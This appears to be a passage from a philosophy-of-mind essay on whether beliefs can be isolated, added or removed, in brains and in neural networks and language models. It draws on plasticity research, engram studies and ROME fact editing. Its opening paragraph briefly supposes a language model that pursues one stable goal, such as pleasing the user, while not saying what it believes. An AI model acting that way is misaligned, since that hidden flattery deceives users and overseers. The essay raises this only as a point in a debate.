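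Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a model has one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Smolin and Wilder's results make the threat seem smaller for the best models, at least for single decisions. Their experiment with lines of reasoning fits the first reply fairly well, although an answer from one line of reasoning usually still helped to predict answers from another. Neither finding shows whether a model would keep a goal through a long task if the wording changed. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest testing this in games by varying the prompt and checking whether the model keeps the same strategy.

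## What learning at different speeds changes in a brain

Churchland thinks very little learning consists of adding and dropping propositions, which is how a mind that stored knowledge as separate propositions should learn. A child with such a mind who heard that whales are mammals would add that sentence and delete "whales are fish". In *Plato's Camera* he distinguishes three levels of learning and gives sentences an important role only at the third.

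### Building a map and reusing it

At the first level, experience gradually changes the strengths of synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. This is how the brain builds its maps of faces, colors and so on, and Churchland thinks it accounts for most of what people learn in their first twenty years or so. He first explains these changes as error correction, the procedure that trained the face network, and later as Hebbian learning, which is more realistic for a brain. Hebbian learning strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, so it needs no teacher to supply the right answers.

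When a baby sees her thousandth face, many of her synapses change a little, which shifts her brain's map of faces. She gains something more like vocabulary than a belief about faces. Beliefs depend on this kind of vocabulary. For example, nobody can believe or doubt that whales are mammals without some way of representing mammals.

The second level is much faster because it applies an existing map to something new. Churchland's main example is Isaac Newton's realization that the force that pulls an apple to the ground might also keep the moon in its orbit. Newton already knew how a thrown stone curves toward the earth. According to Churchland, he began to see the moon as another such object without new concepts or slow retraining, because the same sight of the moon now activated a different prototype.

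We could fairly describe this as coming to believe that the moon is falling, but Newton gained more than that one proposition, because everything he knew about falling bodies now applied to the moon at once. For example, he could calculate how far the moon should fall in one second. The moon is about 60 times as far from the earth's center as an apple is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker there. An apple falls 4.9 meters in its first second, so the moon should fall about 1.4 millimeters below a straight path in one second, and it does. Churchland's theory explains the leap from apple to moon well, but the calculation is harder for it to explain because it looks like reasoning from premises.

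The third level is cultural. People use language, written records and shared standards of evidence to correct one another and to pass on what they have learned. At this level, learning often does mean accepting or rejecting a sentence, but Churchland thinks only humans learn this way.

These three levels leave out single events and everyday facts, such as the smashed tomatoes and the colleague's house in the earlier objection to Churchland. Neuroscientists know of several faster changes in synapses, and one of them could fill this gap.

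### From milliseconds to a single lap

The briefest changes last about a second or less. When a signal reaches a synapse, calcium flows into the end of the nerve fiber and triggers the release of a chemical messenger. Some of the calcium remains briefly, so a second signal soon afterward releases more of the messenger. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues measured this effect in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (2017). When two signals were 50 milliseconds apart, the second produced a response 2.14 times as large as the first. Such changes may help a brain keep something in mind for a few seconds, but they fade too soon to count as forming a belief.

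Spike-timing-dependent plasticity has longer-lasting effects. (A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends.) In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of connected rat neurons in a dish fire 60 times, once a second. The synapse became stronger if the receiving neuron fired within 20 milliseconds after the sending one, and weaker if it fired within 20 milliseconds before.

This is a precise version of Hebb's rule, but it doesn't fit how animals learn from experience. Food may arrive several seconds after the sign that predicts it, and an animal may get only one chance to learn the link. Madar, Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, conclude that the rule is too brief and too weak to explain such learning on its own, and that it has little influence on neurons in living animals. The second conclusion may not hold for every kind of synapse.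 *Wired together, change together* reports that millisecond patterns of firing had lasting effects on how excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones. Either way, one pairing of spikes changes a synapse too little for anyone to match the change with a new belief.

The third kind, behavioral-timescale plasticity, is much more promising. It forms place cells, which are hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Bittner and colleagues recorded from 27 neurons that began with no place field, in mice running laps on a treadmill. In seven neurons, long surges of electrical activity occurred naturally in the neuron's branches, and a place field formed after an average of only 1.4 laps with a surge. In the other 20, the researchers triggered surges by injecting current on about five laps.

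On average, the mouse entered the new field about 3.8 seconds before it reached the point where the surge had occurred. The surge must therefore have strengthened inputs that were active seconds earlier, even though they hadn't made the neuron fire. If the learning rule spans a few seconds, faster mice should also get wider fields, because they run farther in that time. They did, and the field was about 25 centimeters wider for each extra 10 centimeters per second of running speed.

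In brain slices, five pairings of a weak input with a surge roughly tripled the synapse's strength when the two coincided, and doubled it when the input came three quarters of a second before the surge. Bittner and colleagues propose that each active synapse keeps a chemical trace for about a second, and that the surge sends a signal through the whole neuron, changing the synapses that still have a trace.

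Of the changes so far, this one comes closest to adding an item, because it can happen on a single occasion and affects only the inputs that were active at the time. But a place cell, along with many other cells, contributes at most to something like "I am here". To learn in one lap that there is water at the bend, a mouse needs many such changes, including some that connect the place with water.

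In behavioral-timescale plasticity, too, the same surge can add a new place field and remove an old one. If a second surge occurs near an existing place field, the field moves to the new location, as *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* describes. If it occurs far away, the neuron gains a second field and keeps the first. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* attributes the loss of old fields to surges strengthening weak inputs and weakening strong ones. One surge can therefore strengthen some inputs and weaken others, by any amount.

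### A memory that the brain rebuilds each day

A place field that forms in one lap may not last. Vaidya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus*, followed 2,511 neurons in ten mice for a week while the mice learned where to find sugar water on a treadmill. About 35% of the place cells active on the first day had a field in the same place on the second. Only about 6% kept it on all seven days. But a cell became more stable with each day it was active, and by the end of the week stable cells made up most of the active ones. The stable cells also distinguished better between the two places where the mice could get a reward.

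Most of the stable cells responded weakly at the start of each session, which suggests that their synapses had not kept their new strengths overnight. Another apparent surge then restored each cell's field in the same place. Before that surge, only about half of them met the researchers' criteria for a place cell. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the memory is largely an increased likelihood that the same neuron will undergo the same plasticity again.

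If the researchers are right, part of what the mouse keeps overnight is a readiness to relearn quickly. This readiness is much more like a disposition, such as the solubility of salt, than a stored record. A cue may therefore not be enough to activate a dispositional belief, because the brain may first have to change its synapses again. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers inferred the surges from calcium signals. Some residue of the old field also remained to guide the new one.

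### Why a brain might need two speeds

Memories also change over the hours, weeks and years after an event. A new change has to become stable in the first hours, and a brain can acquire one without being able to keep it. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* notes that place fields can appear in a new environment even when a drug blocks NMDA receptors, which let calcium into the receiving neuron. But *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* reports that such drugs prevent new fields from stabilizing.

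The parts of the brain that a memory depends on can change over weeks. In 1992 Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow gave rats electric shocks in a distinctive box and later damaged their hippocampus. Rats operated on one day after the shocks showed almost no fear of the box, while those operated on after 28 days still feared it. The usual explanation is that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually takes over the memory.

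In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need both systems. On their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus records single events quickly and later reactivates them, often during sleep. The cortex learns slowly from a mixture of old and new events, because learning each new fact all at once would damage the knowledge it already stores.

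The stool and table network shows the problem. Give the stool the cue (1, 1)/√2 and the table the overlapping cue (1, 0). After each wrong answer, let the network multiply its error by the cue and add the result to its weights. Starting from zero, it first learns that the stool has three legs, which makes the weights (2.12, 2.12). The table's cue now gives 2.12 legs instead of 1. Correcting this changes the weights to (1, 2.12), and the stool's cue then gives

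(1 + 2.12)/√2 = 2.2

so learning about the table has made the network wrong about the stool. Suppose it now goes back to the stool, then to the table, and keeps alternating. After each round the table's answer is 1, while the stool's is 2.6, then 2.8, then 2.9, and so on toward 3. The weights approach (1, 3.24), which give both answers correctly.

Deep networks that learn a changing stream of data without special precautions also keep forgetting earlier tasks, and they gradually lose the ability to learn new ones (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025, *Learning continually with representational drift*).

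The cortex learns faster when new information fits what it already represents. In a 2007 study, Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats for several weeks to find different flavors of food at different places in an arena. The rats could then learn new pairs of flavors and places in a single trial, and they still remembered these pairs after the researchers damaged the hippocampus 48 hours later. This supports Churchland's view that a slowly learned map makes later learning possible. But each pair the rats added to the map in a single trial looks very much like a separate fact.

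Consolidation isn't itself a way of forming beliefs. A rat that fears the box on day 1 and on day 28 presumably believes throughout that the box is dangerous, although its brain stores that belief differently by day 28.

### The same skill in different neurons

Even a fully learned skill doesn't stay in the same neurons. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained five mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left after white walls and right after black ones. The mice were experts before the recordings began, and their performance stayed mostly stable for a month. On a typical day, about 29% of the active neurons in the parietal cortex carried information about whether the trial was white or black. Only about 2% did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Switching off this region in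 other trained mice reduced their accuracy from about 85% to just above chance, which shows that the mice needed it for the task.

Neuroscientists call this representational drift. To see how a skill might survive it, suppose four neurons respond like this:

| | White walls | Black walls |
|---|---|---|
| At first | (5, 1, 3, 3) | (1, 5, 3, 3) |
| Weeks later | (3, 3, 5, 1) | (3, 3, 1, 5) |

At first only the first two neurons distinguish the walls, and later only the last two do, but the distance between the two patterns is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 both times. *Statistical learning and representational drift* (Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel, 2025) reviews evidence that real drift often preserves such distances. In the mouse auditory cortex, single neurons changed their responses to 15 tones over several days, but the similarities among the patterns of activity for different tones stayed largely the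 same.

These results fit Churchland's account well. He identifies a concept by where its point lies in relation to others, so he can say that the map has stayed the same. If he had used coordinates on fixed axes instead, he would have to say that a mouse's concepts change every few weeks. But the rest of the brain still has to read the map. In the example, an area that subtracts the second neuron's activity from the first's gets 4 on white trials at the start, but weeks later it gets 0, so its output no longer indicates which way to turn.

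Real drift leaves more time to adjust. Driscoll and colleagues could identify the type of trial from the activity of the whole population for over a week without changing their method. In *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, Micou and O'Leary (2026) show that a readout can be adjusted more easily if a few cells change abruptly than if every cell changes slightly. They also show that recorded drift doesn't match the steady accumulation of small random changes.

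The causes of drift are still uncertain. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting cells in another, so drift isn't only random deterioration. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some of it to changes in how animals look at a scene.

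Drift is a large change in the brain without any obvious change in belief, since the mouse seems to know all along that white means left. This counts against the idea that a belief is a particular set of neurons. It doesn't refute Fodor, because a computer can move a file to another part of its memory without changing the sentences in it. But Fodor would need to explain why the moved "files" stay as similar to one another as they were before, which a map theory predicts and a theory of symbols doesn't.

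### Probabilities for a fixed list

Philosophers who measure belief in degrees have a standard rule for learning, called conditionalization. When someone learns that E is true, her new probability for any hypothesis H should be

new P(H) = P(H and E) / P(E)

where the probabilities on the right are her old ones. Suppose a doctor is sure that a patient has either a cold or flu, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. She expects a fever in a quarter of colds and in three quarters of flu cases. Before she takes the patient's temperature, her probabilities are

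cold and fever: 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15

flu and fever: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30

The patient turns out to have a fever, which had a total probability of 0.45. The probability of flu rises to 0.30/0.45, or two thirds, and the probability of a cold falls to one third.

Now suppose the patient has a disease that no one has described yet. Whatever other symptoms the doctor finds, her probabilities for a cold and for flu will still add up to 1. The rule only moves probability among propositions she can already consider, so it can never lead her to the right diagnosis. Infants have the same problem with nearly everything they encounter, because they can't yet consider the relevant propositions.

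The doctor could have reserved some probability for "something else". But to update it, she would have to know how likely a fever is if the patient has something else, and there is no good answer to that. Even if "something else" became almost certain, she still wouldn't have a concept of the new disease.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when a new possibility comes to mind. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. If the doctor reads about the new disease and gives it a probability of 0.4, flu falls to 0.4 and a cold to 0.2. Flu is still twice as likely as a cold, and from then on she can conditionalize as usual.

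Under their rule, the doctor keeps what she had learned from the fever, but she doesn't have to choose 0.4. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have also argued that becoming aware of a possibility can reasonably change the old ratios. For example, the doctor may realize that many of her past "flu" patients probably had the new disease. Flu would then be rarer than she thought, so its probability should fall further than that of a cold. Karni and Vierø could treat this as two steps, first awareness and then new evidence about flu, though in practice the doctor may get both from the same article.

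Neither rule explains where the new concept comes from. A defender of the language of thought can partly explain this by saying that people build new hypotheses from parts they already have. Someone who has symbols for "tallest", "or", "blue" and "green" can already express the meaning of "wudsy", even if she has never thought of it. If a model assigns some probability to everything its symbols can express, it can learn the word by ordinary conditionalization. This works well for concepts made of familiar parts, but Fodor accepted that any others must be innate. Churchland can say instead that training creates a new region on a map, as it did for female faces in Cottrell's network. Conditionalization and first-level learning therefore aren't rivals, since the first distributes confidence among hypotheses and the second helps determine which hypotheses a mind can have.

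### Bees, baboons and newborns

Some animals learn in a way that looks much more like adding a proposition. A honeybee that finds nectar dances in the hive. The angle of her dance shows the food's direction relative to the sun, and the duration shows its distance. Another bee can follow this one dancer and then fly to a place she has never visited. Baboons learn about rank from equally little evidence. According to Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, a baboon that overhears a high-ranking animal scream in fear at a lower-ranking one can work out that their families' ranks have changed.

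The baboon seems to drop one fact about who outranks whom and add another. Slow training of a map can't explain such a quick change. Behavioral-timescale plasticity is fast enough in principle, but most of the evidence for it comes from one part of the rodent hippocampus. This plasticity also doesn't explain how an overheard scream changes an animal's view of two whole families.

Some knowledge comes before experience. Human newborns look longer at a simple pattern arranged like a face than at the same parts scrambled. Patricia Churchland argues in *How do neurons know?* that natural selection can't directly choose the wiring for a domain of knowledge, because it acts on behavior. She is right, but she also allows that selection can favor such wiring indirectly, through the behavior the wiring improves, and nativism requires only this indirect selection.

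### Whether synapses can store numbers

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), C. R. Gallistel and Adam Philip King argue that brains must store symbols, and that synaptic theories of learning don't provide them. They start with the desert ant, which wanders about looking for food and then runs almost straight home. If it has gone 3 meters east and then 4 meters north, its nest is 5 meters away. To keep track of where the nest is, the ant must be able to read a running total of its movements and add each new stretch to it. Gallistel and King conclude that the brain needs a memory that holds quantities in a form that later computations can retrieve and combine.

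They don't think the strength of a synapse can play this role, because it depends on several things, such as how often two events occurred together and how far apart in time they were. A synapse that has doubled in strength may have had a few pairings with no delay or more pairings with a longer delay, and it's impossible to work out which from its strength alone.

This is a good argument about a single synapse, but a population of synapses can preserve information that one synapse loses. In Bittner and colleagues' experiment, the width of the place field reflected how fast the mouse had been running. Arithmetic also doesn't require separate symbols. In 2022, two research groups found that fruit flies represent directions of movement as waves of activity across rows of neurons, and can add directions by adding the waves. This distributed code performs the kind of sum Gallistel and King describe.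 However, it stores the numbers only in temporary activity, so it doesn't explain how an animal remembers a location for days.

Gallistel suspects that the lasting record is a molecule inside the neuron. The best evidence that a cell can store a quantity comes from ferrets. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues stimulated the fibers leading to a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, then sent a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the right moment. It still did so when drugs blocked the neighboring inhibitory neurons, and nothing in the input marked the passing of time, so the cell itself must have stored the interval. But the researchers only saw the cell use the interval to time its own pause, and Gallistel and King need a record that other processes can use.

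Other evidence is weaker. In 2018 David Glanzman's group took RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks and injected it into untrained slugs, which then reacted more strongly to touch. But a general increase in sensitivity is very different from a stored fact. The evidence for synapses is better at present, since changing them creates place fields, and place cells have larger excitatory synapses than silent cells do. Neurons may use both molecules and synapses, and *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* notes that they also adjust how easily they fire. Gallistel and King's claim that brains store readable quantities doesn't depend on the molecular evidence, because a readable record could be a pattern across many synapses, as long as other processes could retrieve it.

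### Training a model and giving it something to read

Language models also learn in more than one way. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights using an enormous amount of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them further using much less. A model can also use information in its context window, the text it is currently processing, which changes its activations but not its weights.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways. One test used statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For some of them, the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model a description and measured the probability it assigned to the right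 name and to three wrong ones. The model was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in its context window, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

"Daphne Barrington is the director" and "the director is Daphne Barrington" express the same proposition. If fine-tuning had added that proposition to the model's store, the order of name and description wouldn't have mattered. Instead, the model had learned something more like a habit of continuing a sentence in one direction. The near-zero score exaggerates the model's lack of knowledge, though. Guessing would have scored 25%, and the model scored lower because it was biased towards names that had come after a description during training.

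The difference was smaller when the facts formed part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects, but replaced the terms with nonsense words. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the hierarchy supported the same answer, but it still did worse than when it had the information in context. When the only fact given about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model was poor at inferring what followed, both after fine-tuning and with the fact in context.

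The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training data, write out reversals and other inferences, and add these to the data before fine-tuning began. On some tests the fine-tuned model then did even better than one with the original data in context. This resembles complementary learning systems, where a fast system replays material to a slow one. McClelland is an author of both papers. But the model wrote down new conclusions, while the hippocampus in the 1995 theory mainly repeats what happened.

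On this evidence, reading a text resembles coming to believe it more than fine-tuning on the text does, because the model can use the information more flexibly. But the model loses the information when the text leaves its context window. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only one model, now old, and used mostly nonsense words. The difference between the two methods may depend on what the model has to learn. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages, where the model had to recognize which strings fit a grammar. Fine-tuning worked better on strings like those in training, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind.

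## Whether a single belief can be isolated, added or removed

People seem to gain and lose beliefs one at a time. It is hard to see how they could if everything they know is stored in the same connection weights. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) concludes that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no beliefs.

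Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology makes specific claims about beliefs, and that nothing in these networks fits those claims. They conclude only that if human memory works like these networks, people do not have beliefs as folk psychology describes them. They take no position on whether memory does work this way. Someone who is sure that people have such beliefs can therefore accept the argument and reject the networks as a theory of memory. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like the argument for that reason.

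### Henry, Alice and Inspector Clouseau

The first premise is that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete, have content, and individually cause behavior and other beliefs.

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has completely forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but has forgotten nothing else. This makes sense to us, so we must think of beliefs as discrete. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could have this belief without knowing something about cars and refrigerators. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that Henry can't lose exactly one belief. In her version, he forgets that he unplugged the phone, so he also stops believing that nobody can reach him by phone. He loses a small cluster of beliefs, which is still very different from losing a little of everything he knows.

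Like the man who went to a café for the coffee and not to see his friend, Alice has two reasons to go to one place. She wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. When she goes there, we assume there is a fact about whether she went for the e-mail, the assistant or both.

In the Inspector Clouseau example, the butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel alone, his belief about the train alone, or both.

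Most earlier models of memory allow these distinctions. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can check whether a search of the network reached that node.

### Sixteen propositions and one more

The second premise is that some connectionist networks have nothing like these nodes. Ramsey and colleagues limit this claim to networks that spread information over many weights and whose individual hidden units (those between input and output) don't stand for anything we could name. The designers must also intend the network as a theory of cognition, not just as an account of how neurons implement inner symbols.

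Ramsey, Stich and Garon's example, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a proposition coded in binary, with eight digits each for the subject and predicate, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "cats have gills". They stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network then correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

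Like the stool and table network, Network A has no part reserved for a single fact. So Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition helped produce its output for another.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and they could not identify any of these differences as the new belief. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they trained Network B separately instead of teaching Network A one more proposition. This kind of training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on exactly the same 16 propositions would probably also differ in many places.

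Ramsey and colleagues have a second argument, which Fodor suggested to them. We expect people who believe that dogs have fur to have something psychological in common, which is why we can generalize about them. But indefinitely many networks could store this information, and Ramsey and colleagues say that these networks have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. Later work makes this claim look too strong, because Laakso and Cottrell found that networks of different sizes can arrange the same colors in the same way, though that isn't the same as sharing a single belief.

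The last step of the argument goes from "nothing in the network fits our idea of a belief" to "there are no beliefs". Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that their planets didn't exist, whereas chemists did conclude that phlogiston didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart. They think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because the new theory contains nothing similar enough to identify them with, but they admit that this is a judgment call.

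### Taking one fact out of shared weights

Some critics replied that the network might store each proposition separately in a way that is hard to see, as a computer can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one.

The stool and table network gives a reason. Its weights were (4, 2)/√2, the sum of a term for the stool's three legs and a term for the table's one. To make it forget the table, subtract the table's term:

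(4, 2)/√2 − (1, −1)/√2 = (3, 3)/√2

stool: (3 × 1 + 3 × 1)/2 = 3

table: (3 × 1 − 3 × 1)/2 = 0

Both weights have changed, but the network gives the same answer about the stool as before, and its answer about the table is now what it would be if it had never learned about the table. So a fact can be spread over every weight in a network and still be removable on its own. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) also claims to have a concrete counterexample to the 1990 argument. Egan describes the counterexample as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

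Removal leaves the other answer unchanged only because the two cues are at right angles. If the stool's cue were (1, 0) and the table's were (0.6, 0.8), their overlap would be 0.6, and the weights (3, −1) would give the right answers, 3 for the stool and 1 for the table. Adding the table's cue to these weights would make them (3.6, −0.2). This would raise the table's answer from 1 to 2, but it would also raise the stool's from 3 to 3.6. In general, an edit of this kind that changes one answer by *d* changes the other by 0.6*d*.

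A larger network has more ways to avoid this. Network A has 68 weights and, in the usual design, five biases (constants added to a unit's input). Holding its 16 answers fixed puts 16 conditions on these 73 numbers, which leaves at least 57 independent directions for small adjustments that preserve those answers. Some of these adjustments would very probably change its answer about fish eggs. So if "discrete" only means that one can add or remove each proposition separately, Network A may well have discrete beliefs after all.

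Clouseau's case is harder. Suppose he stores two facts in two weights. The thought of the train, (1, 1)/√2, should produce an output of 1, meaning that the butler is lying, and so should the thought of the hotel, (1, −1)/√2. The sum of the two terms is (2, 0)/√2, which gives

train: (2 × 1 + 0 × 1)/2 = 1

hotel: (2 × 1 + 0 × −1)/2 = 1

In both cases the whole output comes from the first weight, which multiplies the same input. The network does the same thing whether Clouseau is thinking about the train or the hotel, and no separate part is active in only one case. This is what Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. But we can still subtract the hotel's term, and the network will then reach the conclusion from the train but not from the hotel.

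Whether the train belief caused the conclusion therefore depends on whether a cause has to be a separate part or only something that could be removed separately. The philosopher Andy Clark took the second view, on which a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted that way without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur.

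Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), replied that Clark's test fails when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly rule out his belief about the train as a cause. An experimenter could avoid this error by removing that belief while holding Clouseau's line of thought fixed, so that the hotel never comes to mind. This gives the right result in the two-weight network, because the train's cue then produces 0. Applying it to a person would require a way to hold a line of thought fixed.

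### How much people assume about beliefs

Egan accepts that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity, but she thinks Ramsey and colleagues are wrong to look for it in the network's parts. They find that no discrete part represents a proposition and infer that the representation has no causal role. This follows only if a widely spread representation can't be a cause, which they never argue.

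She compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anemia. In molecular genetics, the gene is one thing with a distinct effect. In biochemistry, its chemical structure may be of no special interest and may not even count as one thing, but the gene still causes the disease. In the same way, a belief could be discrete in psychology without being discrete in a theory of weights.

Ramsey and colleagues had rejected two candidates for beliefs in a network. They argued that a pattern of activity is too brief to be a belief, since people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. A disposition to produce such a pattern does last, but they argued that it can't be active while other dispositions are inactive. Egan sees no reason why the same kind of state should both last and be active in this way. Like Chalmers, she locates lasting beliefs in the network's weights and active beliefs in its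 current activity. This works for the Clouseau network, where the two episodes differ in their cues.

Egan calls her view minimalism. By the age of six or seven, children can competently explain people's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, but she finds no evidence that they have any opinion about how beliefs are built. The theory they use therefore can't depend on such an opinion. The theory would be false only in bizarre circumstances, such as if most people turned out to be robots that Martians controlled remotely.

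This makes folk psychology a little too safe from refutation. Children can be committed to a claim about the brain without having a theory of it. If we say that Alice went to her office for the e-mail and not for her assistant, something in her must have been different from how it would have been if she had gone for her assistant instead. Egan can leave it to scientists to find out what differed. But if they looked everywhere and found no difference, we would have been wrong about Alice, even though her case doesn't involve Martians.

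Keith Frankish thinks that folk psychology is committed to modularity, but that only part of the mind has to be modular. In *Mind and Supermind*, he distinguishes a basic mind, whose beliefs are unconscious and come in degrees, from a "supermind", whose beliefs are all-or-nothing, conscious and often in words. The book's chapter *Propositional modularity* (Frankish 2004) argues that the supermind is modular. If Clouseau says to himself, "The train isn't running, so he's lying," he used the belief about the train, whatever his neurons were doing. This is a natural description of deliberate reasoning, but people do most things without first talking to themselves, and a reviewer of *Mind and Supermind* doubts that all the tensions in folk psychology can be resolved by sorting them into two neat groups.

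Stich soon lost faith in the last step of the 1990 argument. If folk psychology is badly wrong about beliefs, whether they exist depends on how wrong a theory can be before its words stop referring to anything. If a few errors are enough, hardly anything that science describes exists, because nearly every theory contains errors. If a word refers to whatever originally gave rise to its use, perhaps phlogiston exists and is just oxygen. In 1990 Stich and his co-authors thought the right standard lay somewhere in between. A year later he thought there was no such standard, because theories of reference are meant to capture our intuitions, and we don't have clear intuitions about words from seriously mistaken theories. In that case, "there are no beliefs" would be neither true nor false.

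His doubts are only about whether to say that beliefs exist, so they don't settle whether anyone can add or remove a single belief. Experimenters have since tried to do this in both brains and language models.

### Memories in tagged neurons

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. To find the cells involved in one, they use mice with a genetic switch that makes neurons produce a light-sensitive protein if they are active during a chosen period. The researchers can later make the same cells fire by shining light into the brain.

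In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues used this method to give mice a false memory. They tagged cells in the hippocampus while the mice explored a box. The next day, in a different box, they gave the mice electric shocks while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. They didn't show this fear in a third box, so the procedure hadn't simply made them more nervous in general.

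This is good evidence that a specific memory can be added and can then cause behavior, but weaker evidence about the memory's content. The mice behaved as if they believed the first box was dangerous, but they may just have linked it with fear. Folk psychology predicts that someone with the belief would also use it in other ways, such as taking a longer route to avoid the box. The false memory did also produce avoidance, which is some evidence of this wider use.

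Memories can also survive when an animal seems to have lost them. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues taught mice to fear a box, then immediately gave them a drug that stops the brain from making new proteins. The mice later showed little fear in the box. But when the researchers used light to activate the cells tagged during learning, the mice froze. So failing to act on a memory, even with the right cue, doesn't show that the memory is gone. This counts against identifying a belief with a person's normal dispositions, although someone who favors dispositions could include how the mouse would react to the light.

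The closest test of modularity comes from a 2018 study by Kareem Abdou, Kaoru Inokuchi and colleagues. They taught mice to fear two tones, one soon enough after the other that the two memories shared many neurons. When they weakened only the synapses that belonged to one memory, the mice lost their fear of that tone but still feared the other. The lost fear returned when they strengthened the synapses again.

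If two memories share neurons but can be switched off separately, the first commitment of modularity holds for them, and more literally than in the stool and table network, because each memory had some synapses of its own. But two tones reach the brain as quite different signals. Two beliefs about the same subject, such as that the hotel is closed and that it is expensive, might be much harder to separate. None of these studies followed the memory long enough to show what happens if the cells supporting it change over weeks, as the cells supporting a skill did in other experiments.

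### Editing one fact in a language model

Researchers can change any weight in a language model and then ask it as many questions as they like. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a single fact and to rewrite that fact there.

The researchers used causal tracing to find where the model retrieves a fact. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model continues with "Seattle". When they added random noise to the activations for "The Space Needle", the model no longer gave this answer. They then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers, at the last token of the subject, was often enough to bring "Seattle" back. They concluded that these layers look up facts about the subject.

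To rewrite a fact, they treated one of the weight matrices in these layers as a larger version of the stool and table network, in which a cue *k* for the subject produces an answer *v*. Their method, rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes the matrix *W* like this:

new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The term *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the answer the researchers want and the one *W* gives now. The matrix *C*, which they estimated from a large sample of text, records the directions the model's other cues tend to point in. Multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, turns the change away from those directions.

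The overlapping cues show how this works. If *C* is built from the stool's cue, (1, 0), and the table's, (0.6, 0.8), then *C*⁻¹*k* for the table is (0, 1.25). To raise the table's answer by 1, the formula changes the weights from (3, −1) to (3, 0.25):

stool: 3 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 3

table: 3 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 2

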